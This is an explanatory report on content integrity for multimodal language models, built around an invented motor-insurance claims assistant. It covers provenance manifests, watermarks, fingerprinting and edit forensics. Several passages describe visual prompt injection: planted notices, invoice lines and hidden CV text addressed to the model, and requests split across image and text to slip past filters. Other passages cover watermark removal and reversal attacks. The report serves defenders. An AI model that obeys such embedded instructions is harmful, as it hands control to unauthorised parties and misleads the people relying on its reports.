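# Content integrity in multimodal language models: keeping image and text inputs consistent and untampered

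## What content integrity means and how a multimodal model reads images and text

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text, images or actions. Companies use these models to read invoices, describe photographs and operate software from screenshots. Content integrity means that a model's inputs and outputs have not been altered since a known point, agree with each other, and carry no instructions from an unauthorised party.

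Research on image integrity long focused only on whether someone had altered the file. In *Multimedia Semantic Integrity Assessment Using Joint Embedding Of Images And Text* (2017), Jaiswal, Sabir and colleagues also considered whether an image is consistent with its text. Their example was an unaltered photograph of the half-scale Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas with a caption that placed it in France. Models that follow written instructions have since added another concern, because a sentence inside an image can change what they do.

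### A damage claim

An invented example helps separate these concerns. A motor insurer runs an assistant built on a multimodal model. A policyholder uploads a photograph of a dented car door, types a description of what happened and attaches the garage's invoice as a PDF. The assistant retrieves similar past claims from the insurer's archive, with their photographs, descriptions and payments, and writes a report recommending how much to pay. A human adjuster reads the report and acts on it, often without opening the attachments.

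The policyholder and the garage both gain from a higher payment, so either might tamper with the claim. Problems can also arise when nobody is cheating. For example, people pick the wrong photograph from their phone, and upload forms shrink pictures until the damage is hard to see.

### Four properties

A file is *unaltered* if the photograph that reaches the assistant is, byte for byte, the one that left the phone. The usual test is a hard hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if any byte it covers changes. If the insurer's app computes the code at the moment of capture and the insurer's server gets the same code on arrival, nobody changed the covered bytes in between. The test does not cover anything that happened before the app computed the first code.

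*Known origin* means that the insurer can tell who or what produced the file and what has happened to it since. This recorded history is the file's provenance. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, defines a format for cryptographically signed provenance records. Each record is called a manifest, and users see it under the name Content Credentials.

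*Agreement* means that the image and the text describe the same thing. For example, the description mentions the rear left door and the photograph shows a dent in that door. A modality conflict occurs when the image supports one answer and the accompanying text supports another. A special case is the out-of-context pair, in which a genuine image has a caption that describes a different event, place, person or time.

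*Authorised instructions.* Only parties with the right to direct the assistant do so. The insurer writes the standing instructions, and the adjuster may add requests. The claimant supplies facts but has no say in how the assistant weighs them. If the assistant follows a line addressed to it in the invoice, the insurer has suffered a visual prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction that someone other than the user or operator placed in an image, page or screenshot.

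Each of these properties can hold while others fail, which is the main reason no single check is enough. Suppose the claimant's phone signs every picture it takes. The morning after a hailstorm, the claimant photographs a dent that a parking post made in the spring and writes that hail caused it. The signature is valid, the date is right and the image is unaltered, but the description is false. The signature was not designed to verify the description. In C2PA's implementation guidance, the entries in a manifest are "assertions", which are statements that some actor makes about a file. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), a credential that passes its checks tells a user that nobody has tampered with the record, that the signer appears on a known trust list, and that the record belongs to this particular file. The paper calls the system "not a cure-all for misinformation" and describes it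 as a complement to fact-checking and forensic work.

Now suppose the claimant parks in front of a wall where somebody has hung a printed notice addressed to automated claims systems. The photograph is unedited and signed, and the caption ("my car outside the garage") is accurate, so file verification finds no problem. But the notice is still an instruction from someone with no authority over the assistant.

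An image and its typed description can also agree perfectly when the image's origin is unknown and the event never happened, because an image generator can produce exactly the dent that the description mentions. A competent forger aims for this agreement, so it is weak evidence of honesty. A manifest may correctly record that a named garage took a picture and then retouched it, in which case the origin is known but the file has been altered. An upload form that recompresses a genuine photograph also alters the file, but harms no one. A failed check is therefore a reason to look again, but only sometimes a sign of fraud.

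### From image file to tokens

How a picture can mislead a model depends on what the model receives, which is much less than the full image file. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). To take in a photograph, a system must convert it into vectors of the same length. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design, in which an image encoder extracts features from the picture, a projector maps them into the language model's vector space, and the language model processes the result together with the text.

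Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current family of models in enough detail to follow the claimant's photograph through the steps. The Gemma 4 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and have between 2.3 and 31 billion parameters.

Software first decodes the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Gemma's resizing procedure takes only this grid from the file, so the capture date, the location and any manifest are left out. The model can use them only if the insurer's software passes them separately as text.

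Resizing follows, and here most of the picture disappears. The operator chooses a maximum number of image tokens, N, from the values 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120. Each token will stand for a square of 48 by 48 pixels. For an image of height H and width W, the software computes a scaling factor

f = √(N × 48² / (H × W)),

multiplies both sides of the image by f, and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48. It then redraws the picture at that size by bicubic interpolation, in which every new pixel is a weighted mixture of neighbouring old ones.

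An ordinary 12-megapixel phone photograph is 4,032 pixels wide and 3,024 high. With a budget of 280 tokens, the scaling factor is about 0.23, and the photograph shrinks to 912 by 672 pixels after rounding, or 19 by 14 squares. The model receives 266 tokens and about 5% of the original pixel count. With the largest budget, the photograph shrinks to 1,824 by 1,344 pixels, which gives 1,064 tokens and about 20% of the original pixel count.

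The choice of budget matters most for small print. On InfographicVQA, a test with questions about text-heavy graphics, Google DeepMind reports that the 31-billion-parameter model's score falls from 92.0 with 1,120 tokens to 82.8 with 280, and the 12-billion-parameter model's falls from 88.4 to 58.7. An insurer that picks the smaller budget to save money may get noticeably less accurate readings of invoices, and the adjuster, who opens the full-size file, would have no way to tell.

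Other models handle large images by splitting them into tiles. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes one design without tiling and one with it. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, pads every image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. InternVL3.5 can split a large image into tiles and encode each one independently, at 448 by 448 pixels and 256 tokens per tile. Tiling keeps more detail, but a scratch that runs across two tiles is encoded as two separate scratches, which the language model has to piece together.

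Gemma's software divides the resized photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 2,394 of them at the 280-token setting. The image encoder, which in the 31-billion-parameter model is a network of 27 layers and 550 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patch's position and the rest of the picture. The system then pools each block of three by three patches into a single vector, called a soft token. In this example, a soft token summarises a square of the original photograph more than 200 pixels on a side. Soft tokens enter the language model alongside the text. Unlike a text token, which comes from a fixed vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, a soft token is computed from pixels and matches no entry in any vocabulary, so nobody can look up its meaning.

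The projection step varies between models. In Qwen3-VL, a small two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of features into one token of the width the language model expects (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model has no image encoder. It multiplies the colour values of each 48-by-48-pixel square by one large matrix, adds the square's coordinates and passes the result to the language model. A defence that inspects an image encoder's output for signs of tampering therefore can't be used on this model.

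The tokenizer converts the typed description into tokens. For the PDF invoice, software can extract the stored text and pass it on as text, or render each page as an image and send it through the image steps. Some systems do both.

### Why words in a picture can act as instructions

None of these steps separates the words in a picture from the rest of it, and developers train models extensively to read those words. Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL on about 30 million samples of text in images gathered in-house and about 30 million synthetic ones in additional languages. For documents, it used 3 million PDFs from the web and another 4 million internal documents. This training is why the model can find the total on an invoice. The model can also read every other line on the page, including one that the garage added for the assistant to read.

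Once the soft tokens are in the sequence, very little distinguishes them from the other tokens. Some systems put a marker before and after the image. In *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025), these markers show the language model where the image begins and ends, but not whose instructions to follow. The chat format that Google DeepMind publishes for Gemma 4 lists markers for system, user and model turns, tool declarations and tool calls, but none for untrusted content. An application normally places an uploaded image inside the user's turn, so even a model that followed every marker would give the garage's invoice the same authority as the request it came with.

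Language models had this gap before they accepted images. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) observe in *ASIDE* that current language models have no built-in mechanism to distinguish input they should execute from input they should only process. A word has the same vector whether it appears in the operator's instructions or in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer its role from context. Developers try to mark the difference with explanatory sentences and special tokens, but Zverev's group had found in earlier measurements that these were insufficient.

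In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database engine separately so that it can never treat the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no place for the same barrier, because it only ever predicts the next token. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text addressed to the model. The insurer's assistant is in much the same position, except that the untrusted input comes from a garage instead of a job applicant.

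He considers it possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks. Zverev and colleagues are more hopeful, since they propose to build the missing distinction into the model. Their method rotates the vector of every token that the application has labelled as data, so the same word is represented differently as an instruction and as data from the first layer onwards. After ordinary fine-tuning, their models scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than conventional ones on a test of whether a model carries out a stray command in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. The average success rate of actual attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The method requires knowing in advance which input is data, as the insurer does with an invoice. These were text models, so it remains unclear whether the rotation works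 as well on soft tokens. For now, David C's caution is the safer assumption for anyone running a system.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and one written in an image, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. The models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often. Words in images can still be harmful, because the same models followed an image instruction almost every time when it stood alone. The preference for typed text comes from training, in which instructions nearly always arrive as text. Zhang and colleagues found it largely absent in models before instruction training, and they could weaken it by fine-tuning a model on harmless instructions in image form. A developer might weaken it this way by accident. An injected line on an invoice also need not contradict the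 insurer's instructions. If those instructions don't cover a point, the situation looks more like the test in which the image instruction stood alone.

Yeon, Ha and colleagues point out in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* that an attacker can also split a harmful request between image and text, so that a filter on either one detects nothing harmful.

### Where the claim can go wrong

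*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies a central weakness in how these models mix trusted instructions with text from images, retrieved documents, captions and tool results. The insurer's assistant mixes nearly all of these. The table traces the claim from the phone to the adjuster.

| Point | What can happen | Who may cause it | Property that fails |
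|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of photograph | A genuine picture of another car, or of older damage | Claimant, on purpose or by mistake | Agreement |
| Scene in front of the camera | A sign or note addressed to the assistant | Anyone who can put writing in view | Authorised instructions |
| Photograph before upload | Retouched damage, or a generated picture | Claimant or garage | Unaltered file; known origin |
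| Typed description | A false cause, date or place; a line addressed to the assistant | Claimant | Agreement; authorised instructions |
| PDF invoice | A changed amount; stored text that differs from the visible page; a line addressed to the assistant | Claimant or garage | Unaltered file; agreement; authorised instructions |
| Upload and conversion | Lost detail, cropped edges, a missing manifest | The insurer's own software, or a sender who exploits it | Unaltered file; known origin |
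| Archive of past claims | A planted record, or a photograph filed with the wrong description | An earlier claimant, an employee or an intruder | Any of the four |
| The assistant's report | Damage that the photograph does not show, or a wrong total | The model, with no attacker needed | Agreement, between output and input |
| Report after delivery | Changed figures, or a copy without its source | Anyone who handles the report | Unaltered file; known origin |

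The archive is worth re-examining because checks on today's uploads would miss a record planted there earlier. Someone may have planted such a record months ago, in a claim that the insurer refused, and the present claimant may be entirely honest.

The last safeguard in the table, the adjuster, is not very strong. The assistant cannot pay anyone, which limits the direct harm an injected instruction can do. But if the adjuster approves most reports unchanged, someone who controls the report has almost as much control over the payment.

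### The order of work

A defender has to check content roughly in the order it is processed, because each step destroys evidence that an earlier check would have used. The defender first verifies the original file, because decoding discards the manifest and any recompression changes the hard hash. Many images will arrive with no provenance information. For these, the defender looks for traces of editing, again in the original file, since resizing tends to blur them.

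The next step is to control the conversion, so that the model receives what a human reviewer would see in the same file. After that come measures to contain instructions, so that writing in the photograph or the invoice cannot direct the assistant. Comparing the text with the image is worthwhile only once these steps are in place, because a model that follows instructions in a picture cannot be relied on to judge whether the picture fits its caption. Stored images and descriptions need their own protection before the assistant may cite a past claim as a precedent.

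Once the report exists, the insurer checks it against the photograph and the invoice, and marks it so that the adjuster and any later reader can confirm where it came from and that nobody has changed it. The last step is to test the whole system, which has to be done on complete claims, with the photograph, description, invoice and archive together, because two checks that work separately can still miss a problem when combined. For example, the insurer might verify the original file while the assistant reads a different copy.

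## Verifying where an image came from and whether it has changed

A signed manifest is the best evidence the insurer can get about where a photograph came from, but it is only useful if the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Software called a validator checks the manifest, following the procedure in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. The steps below come from version 2.3, which C2PA launched in February 2026. C2PA revises the specification often, so anyone building a validator should look for a newer version first. A validator may ignore parts of a manifest that it doesn't recognise and process the rest, so an outdated one can pass a file without checking the whole manifest.

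### Checking a manifest step by step

A manifest contains assertions (for example, the camera model or an edit), a claim and a signature. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signature covers the claim. If someone alters an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they also update the hash in the claim, the signature is no longer valid.

The validator first has to find the manifest, which is normally inside the image file. If it isn't there, the validator can follow a link in the web response that delivered the file or an address in the file's ordinary metadata, or look for a neighbouring file with the same name and the extension .c2pa. A file can hold a series of manifests, one for each time a tool signed it, and the last is the active one. All of them belong in a single store. If an image contains two stores, the validator treats it as if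 it had none. PDF invoices are an exception because PDF software can append updates to the end of a document, and each update may have its own store.

The signer signs with a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the signer's identity. The validator next checks that the signature fits the public key and that a chain of certificates leads from the signer to an authority on a trust list. C2PA maintains one such list, and a validator's operator can add others. A mathematically valid signature can still fail to lead to a listed authority, for example because a forger issued their own certificate or because an honest camera maker uses an authority that isn't on the list.

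Signing certificates expire. If the signer obtained a time-stamp from a trusted time-stamping authority, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid at that moment, and the manifest can remain valid indefinitely. Without a time-stamp, the manifest fails validation once the certificate expires, even if nobody has changed the file. A photograph that passed this year might therefore fail when an adjuster looks it up as a precedent in three years, so the insurer should store the validator's result with the claim. A time-stamp also proves that the signed file existed by a certain date, but the picture itself may be older, since someone could have signed it long after it was taken.

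An authority can also revoke a certificate early, usually because someone has stolen or misused the key. The validator can check for revocation online, but C2PA makes this check optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is validating. An insurer that validates claims on its own servers has good reason to check every time. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6 III camera after a user found a way to get a genuine signature on an image that combined a real photograph with other material. A validator that skipped the check could have kept accepting those signatures. Even with the check, a signature with a trusted time-stamp from before the revocation can be accepted, so forgeries made before anyone noticed the problem may still pass.

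The validator then recomputes the hash of every assertion and compares it with the hash recorded in the claim. It rejects the manifest if it contains an assertion the claim doesn't list, or if it doesn't contain exactly one hard hash of the image.

Last, the validator recomputes the hard hash. It hashes the file's bytes, except those that hold the manifest (which could not contain a hash of itself), and compares the result with the hash that the signer stored. A mismatch can mean that someone changed the file or that the validator found the wrong manifest. The validator cannot distinguish the two, and rejects the manifest either way.

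A signer may leave other parts of the file out of the hash, such as some of the ordinary metadata. The validator then reports additional exclusions in an informational message, and the file still passes. C2PA warns that exclusions and padding together may allow an attacker to replace some bytes without invalidating the hash. The insurer should make sure that its software doesn't discard the validator's message, and should ignore a capture date that is in an excluded part.

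Suppose the garage opens the claimant's signed photograph in an editor, brightens it and signs the result. The new manifest lists the original as an *ingredient* and includes the original's manifest. The validator checks the signatures and assertions of every ingredient, including the ingredients' own ingredients. It cannot recompute the original's hard hash because it does not have the original file, so the insurer relies on the garage's editing software having checked the photograph when opening it. A later signer may remove some assertions from an earlier manifest, but never the record of edits or the hard hash.

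### What a pass proves

A passed check proves that the covered bytes have not changed since the holder of a particular key signed them, and that the holder's certificate was acceptable at the time. If the insurer trusts the signer, it also has reason to believe the assertions.

The description can still be false, as the hail claim showed. The scene can also be faked, because a phone pointed at a good print of somebody else's damaged car will take and sign a genuine photograph of the print.

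If the file passes validation, the insurer should first check how it began. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest must record whether the signer created the file from scratch or opened an existing one for editing. For a new file with content in it, the manifest must also give a source type, which distinguishes a camera capture from an image generator's output. The insurer should also note which assertions the signer created and which it gathered from elsewhere. The signature protects both kinds from alteration, but the signer may never have checked the gathered ones.

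### Why the check comes before resizing

No validator can match a resized copy to the hard hash of the original, even when the two look the same.

The insurer's own software can therefore create false alarms. If the upload form strips the manifest, an honestly signed photograph looks as if it never had one. If the form keeps the manifest but recompresses the picture, the validator reports the same hash mismatch it would report if the claimant had painted in a dent. In either case, nobody can tell from the processed copy what happened.

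The server should validate the bytes as they arrive, store the untouched original with the validator's full report, and only then make the smaller copy. The insurer could have its converter sign that copy and list the original as an ingredient. A later reader could then trace the copy to the original, but would still need the original file to check its hash.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

An image can easily lose its manifest, but two other techniques can sometimes help find it again. One is an invisible watermark, a signal embedded in the image itself. An encoder alters the pixel values slightly, and a decoder later extracts a short message, often an identifier that points to a manifest in a database. In a simple scheme, each bit of the identifier has its own faint, noise-like pattern, which the encoder adds to the picture for a 1 and subtracts for a 0. The decoder recovers each bit by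 measuring how the picture correlates with that bit's pattern. Since every pattern extends over the whole picture, most bits survive recompression or moderate scaling.

Some bits will still come out wrong, so the decoder has to accept near misses, and near misses can occur by chance. Suppose that an identifier has 32 bits and the decoder tolerates up to 4 wrong ones. The number of strings it would accept for one identifier is

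1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449,

where the terms count the strings with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 wrong bits. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible strings. A random string therefore matches with probability 41,449/2³², or about 1 in 100,000.

False matches become more likely as more photographs are tested or more identifiers are stored. An insurer that tested a million unmarked photographs against this one identifier would expect about ten false matches. With 10,000 identifiers in the database, a single unmarked photograph would have roughly a 9% chance of matching one of them. A 64-bit identifier with the same tolerance lowers the chance per identifier to about 1 in 27 trillion, but an image can hold only a limited amount of hidden data. The calculation also assumes that the decoder extracts random bits from an unmarked image. A particular decoder may not, so a buyer should ask for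 its false positive rate on ordinary photographs.

Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem than chance. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that draws on other groups' experiments, concludes that skilled attackers can remove even the most robust invisible watermarks. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues won a watermark removal competition at the NeurIPS 2024 conference with near-perfect removal and very little loss of image quality. In 2025, Fu, Carter and colleagues found that editing an image with a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators, can break watermarks designed to survive ordinary distortions. An honest claimant who tidies up a photograph with an AI tool might therefore erase a watermark without knowing it was there.

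Forging a watermark is harder but possible. Young and colleagues judge that transferring a watermark from one picture to another is difficult with conventional signal processing and easier with machine learning, though they give no success rates. After such a transfer, the decoder would extract a genuine identifier that belongs to a different picture. They also warn that anyone with free access to a decoder could use its output to work out how the watermark functions. They recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a decoder to the public. A watermark is therefore useful for finding a manifest, but it is poor evidence without a manifest to support it.

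Fingerprinting software computes a short code from an image's broad features and looks for similar codes in a database, without adding anything to the image. One simple method shrinks the image to 8 by 8 grey squares and uses one bit per square to record whether it is lighter or darker than average. Two copies of a photograph saved at different quality settings will have the same or nearly the same 64 bits. Other methods break the image down into waves or use a machine learning model.

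The same coarseness limits what a fingerprint can show. With the 8-by-8 method, each bit summarises 504 by 378 pixels of the claimant's photograph, so someone could paint a scratch into the door without changing any bit. Two unrelated pictures can share a fingerprint by accident, and an attacker can also create such a match deliberately or alter a picture just enough to avoid one. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches.

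Fingerprints are still useful for searching the insurer's archive. If a claimant submits a photograph that somebody else used in a claim two years ago, a fingerprint search can find the match even if the photograph has been resaved and slightly trimmed. The search would miss a new photograph of the same dent taken from another angle, because it compares whole pictures and doesn't recognise objects within them.

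### What the three methods achieve together

Young and colleagues worked out what a validator could conclude if a file had a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. They assumed that a provider generates and signs the image online, in a well-protected data centre, and keeps a database for each method. Every watermark identifier and every fingerprint points to a stored manifest. The validator tries the attached manifest first, then the watermark, then the fingerprint. Each time it reaches a manifest, it compares the hard hash with the file.

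The attached manifest can be present with a matching hash, present with a different hash, or absent. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible outcomes, including a failed connection and a pointer to a manifest that is missing from the database. The team compiled 60 combinations of these outcomes that attacks or errors might produce. Only 20 of them justify high confidence that the file is the one the provider signed and that its provenance record is unchanged.

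Those 20 combinations follow two routes. In 16, the attached manifest validates and its hash matches the file, so the validator can stop there, even if the watermark is missing or the fingerprint is contradictory. In the remaining 4, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Two of these cover files that have lost their manifest, and the other two cover files with an attached manifest that doesn't match, possibly because somebody swapped it for another.

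The other 40 combinations are much weaker. In 10 of them, the validator finds a watermark, but the hash in the stored manifest differs from the file's, so the content has probably changed since signing. In another 18, a fingerprint match is the only evidence, and Young and colleagues give these their lowest confidence level. In the last 12, the validator can't establish anything.

These numbers are counts of combinations, so they don't imply that a third of real files will pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result until far more devices and programs sign what they produce. The analysis is also theoretical, with no trial on a collection of attacked images, and Microsoft helped found C2PA. But the central conclusion follows from how hard hashes work, and the study openly discusses the weaknesses of manifests.

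The watermark route gives a firm answer only when a file has lost its manifest but everything the hard hash covers is intact, for instance because an upload form removed the metadata and left the picture alone. Watermarks survive recompression, but a recompressed file no longer matches the hash and so drops to low confidence. After a screenshot, the watermark may still reveal where the image came from, but a person has to compare the screenshot with the original.

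Even when a fingerprint leads to a manifest whose hash matches the file exactly, Young and colleagues rate the result a "possible match" and require human review because, they say, fingerprints can be too coarse. This rating is hard to follow, since an exact hash match should prove the same thing however the manifest was found. If the watermark is missing, there is a better reason for caution. A file identical to the watermarked original should still contain the watermark, so its absence suggests an error somewhere in the system.

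For the insurer, the assumptions matter more than the totals. A photograph from a claimant's phone will seldom have a watermark or appear in a fingerprint database, so the insurer can usually check only the attached manifest. Watermarks are more likely to help with an AI-generated image of a dent, if the provider marks its output, as several laws now require. Someone using an open-source generator can avoid the watermark.

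Young and colleagues recommend that tools for the general public show only high-confidence results, because people tend to read too much into weak ones. They recommend that forensic investigators have access to the rest. An insurer could likewise show its adjusters only the high-confidence results and give its fraud team access to the rest.

### Making real images look synthetic, and the reverse

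A provenance system can mislead people even when every signature in it is sound. Young and colleagues describe *reversal attacks*, which make a genuine image look synthetic or a synthetic image look genuine.

In one scenario, an attacker wants to discredit a real photograph. The attacker makes a trivial change to it with an AI editing tool, which signs the result with an accurate record that AI modified part of the picture. A checker that reads only the watermark then labels the whole photograph as AI-generated. Viewers dismiss a real event as fake, even though no one has forged anything.

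The same thing can happen to an honest claimant. Someone who photographs a dented door may use the phone's eraser to remove a passer-by in the background, and some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it. An assistant that turned "AI was used" into "synthetic image" would reject a valid claim. The study's remedy is to read the full manifest and show the user a thumbnail of the original and the edited area, so that the adjuster can see that the edit affected the pavement and not the door. This only works if the editing tool recorded the area and every later platform preserved the record. Young and colleagues also suggest a shared store where photographers could deposit manifests when they take pictures, so that a later version signed as synthetic could be compared with the dated original. No such store exists yet on the scale this would need.

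In the second scenario, the reverse of the first, an attacker generates a picture, removes its manifest and watermark, and attaches a new manifest that describes it as a camera capture. The attacker signs the new manifest with a certificate stolen from a real device. The hard hash matches because the attacker signed the finished picture. If the certificate's owner has reported the theft and the trust lists are up to date, the picture fails validation or the validator displays a warning. Until then, the picture passes with high confidence. The proposed remedies are prompt revocation, regular updates to the trust lists, and certificates that indicate how well the signing device protects its key.

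The third scenario involves ordinary metadata, such as the Exif fields in which cameras record the date and time. Nothing protects these fields, so anyone can edit them to make an old event look recent or a recent one look old. A well-designed validator ignores them and shows only signed information. If the insurer's software passes an unsigned Exif date to the assistant, a claimant could pass off a photograph taken in the spring as one taken the morning after the hailstorm. The software should either withhold the date or label it as unsigned, and the report to the adjuster should include the same label.

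### How far to trust the signing device

The attacker in the second scenario has to steal a certificate, but the owner of an ordinary offline device may not need to. Most computers give their owner complete control, so the owner can replace or modify the program that writes the manifest. Security hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but does much less to stop another program on the same machine from using it. The owner can therefore produce a manifest with a valid signature and a matching hash but false assertions. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder cannot support high-confidence results, because the validator can confirm that the file has not changed since signing but not that the device described it correctly.

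Devices differ in how well they can protect the signing process. Expensive cameras may include a secure chip that simple ones lack. Phones offer better protection than PCs because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has broken the system's restrictions, and can confirm cryptographically that the expected signing program is running unmodified. An attacker who defeats those protections can still make the phone sign whatever they like. According to Young and colleagues, the lasting solution is to build secure enclaves into devices. These are protected areas of hardware that the owner's other software cannot interfere with. The picture data must also travel from the sensor to the enclave over a protected path, or an attacker could substitute another image and the enclave would sign it.

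Signing only in the cloud would avoid the problem, but people often need to record events where they have no connection. C2PA therefore indicates how secure the signer is. Its conformance program tests products and certificate authorities against the specification and security requirements, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a guide for developers, describes two assurance levels. A higher level means greater confidence that what a product signs reflects its intended behaviour. C2PA sets each product's maximum level based on its security design, but an individual copy may receive a certificate at a lower level. A dedicated field in the signing certificate records the level, and any validator can read it.

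Young and colleagues associate these levels with the release of version 2.3, although the specification's list of changes doesn't include them. The detailed requirements are in the conformance program's documents. There is no settled guidance yet on how to present the levels to users, so one platform may show them and another may hide every manifest at the lower level. The insurer needs its own rule. For example, it could accept level 2 signatures as sufficient evidence of an unedited capture and treat level 1 signatures as supporting evidence only.

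The insurer must base its decision on a validator running on its own server, because malicious software on a claimant's phone can intercept a result and replace a failure with a pass. The insurer's app may also check the photograph first, to warn an honest user about a problem.

### Missing manifests and the decision to make

Most photographs that reach the insurer will have no manifest. Many phones and cameras never create one, some social media sites remove metadata during upload, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's manifest. A dishonest claimant can also easily remove a manifest, but there are so many innocent causes that a missing one is almost no evidence of dishonesty.

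A missing manifest is weak evidence of tampering when few honest photographs have one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 2% of claim photographs are tampered with, that none of those has a valid manifest, and that 5% of the honest ones do. Among photographs without a manifest, 2.1% are tampered with, barely more than the 2% among all photographs. If 90% of honest photographs had a manifest, that share would rise to about 17%. A missing manifest would then be a reasonable ground for a closer look, although five out of six of those photographs would still be honest. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more suspicious of unsigned content as signing spreads, and worry about what this will mean for people who record abuses with whatever device they have. In insurance, the suspicion would fall on claimants with older phones.

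The table shows how to handle each result. A manifest can fail validation for several reasons, and the insurer should keep the validator's specific failure code because a changed file and an unknown signer call for different responses.

| Validation result | What it establishes | What remains open | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest, trusted signer | The covered bytes are unchanged since this signer signed them | Whether the assertions and the scene are true | Record the signer, assurance level and source type, then compare the image with the description |
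| Invalid: the hash does not match | This manifest does not fit this file | Recompression, retouching or the wrong manifest | Ask for the original file, and do not attribute the manifest's content to its signer |
| Invalid: the signature fails or the certificate is revoked | The manifest is not reliable evidence of who signed the file | Whether anyone changed the picture itself | Treat the image as unsigned and inform the fraud team |
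| Invalid: the signer is on no trust list | Someone outside the list signed the file | Who that was, and how secure their device is | Treat the image as unsigned, unless the insurer has its own grounds to trust the signer |
| Recovered through a watermark, and the hash matches | The same as a valid attached manifest | How the file lost its manifest, or why it has a different one | Accept the recovered manifest and note that it was recovered |
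| Recovered through a watermark, but the hash does not match | The image may derive from a registered one | How much has changed, and whether the match is false or forged | Have a person compare the image with the registered version |
| Absent, with no watermark found | Nothing | Origin and editing history | Do not penalise the claimant, and examine the original file for traces of editing |

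## Looking for edits in images that carry no provenance

Most photographs will reach the insurer without a manifest, so any evidence of editing has to come from the picture itself. Forensic software looks for regions with a different history from the rest of the image. Its results are less certain than those of a signature check, because it infers editing from indirect traces.

### The traces that editing leaves

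The pixels of a camera sensor respond slightly differently to light, which gives every photograph a faint noise pattern. A region pasted from another photograph has a different pattern. Software can look for this inconsistency within a single image, although linking an image to a particular camera requires other images from the same camera. TruFor, a widely used detector, looks for such inconsistencies with a neural network that estimates the noise typical of a camera model.

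Compression leaves a second kind of evidence. JPEG software divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, which describe its coarse and fine detail. It then divides each coefficient by a fixed step and rounds the result. Suppose the step for one coefficient is 5 when a phone saves the picture and 3 when editing software saves it again. After the first save, the coefficient can only be 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and so on. Dividing these by 3 and rounding gives 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the values 1, 4 and 6 hardly ever occur. If someone pastes in material that never went through the first save, the missing values reappear in that region. The detector CAT-Net looks for such inconsistencies.

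A pasted piece usually has to be resized or rotated to fit, and the editing software calculates its new pixels from neighbouring ones. If the piece doubles in size by simple interpolation, every second pixel is the average of the two beside it, and software can detect this pattern. The insurer's own converter leaves the same kind of pattern across the whole picture, so this search needs the original file.

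Lighting can also reveal an edit, since highlights and shadows should match the same light sources throughout the scene. These clues survive compression and resizing, but they are hard to measure on a car because a curved, glossy door reflects its surroundings and a real dent can look inconsistent with the lighting.

AI editing weakens several of these traces because the software generates new pixels to match the surroundings instead of copying them from elsewhere. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, such edits leave fewer signs of pasting but may still leave unusual local noise or other synthesis artefacts. High-quality reprinting and lamination can suppress some of these artefacts too. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) presents a detector trained on the traces of diffusion models. It improves on general noise analysis but sometimes marks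 an untouched object as well as the edit, or marks a conspicuous untouched object and misses the edit.

### Whether an image is edited, and where

A classifier labels the whole image as edited or unedited, while a localisation method marks the pixels that appear edited, an area called a mask. The insurer needs both, because a claimant may have edited the photograph only to erase a passer-by, leaving the dent unchanged.

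Researchers score a mask by its overlap with the edited region. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. The F1 score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. If the edited region and the mask each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the IoU is 0.33 and the F1 score is 0.5. For classifiers, F1 combines the share of edited images found with the share of flagged images that were edited. Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector scores a random edited item higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

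### Detectors built on multimodal models

An adjuster can't tell from a mask why a region is suspicious. Multimodal models can give the reasons in words. *FakeShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early detector of this type, first released in 2024.

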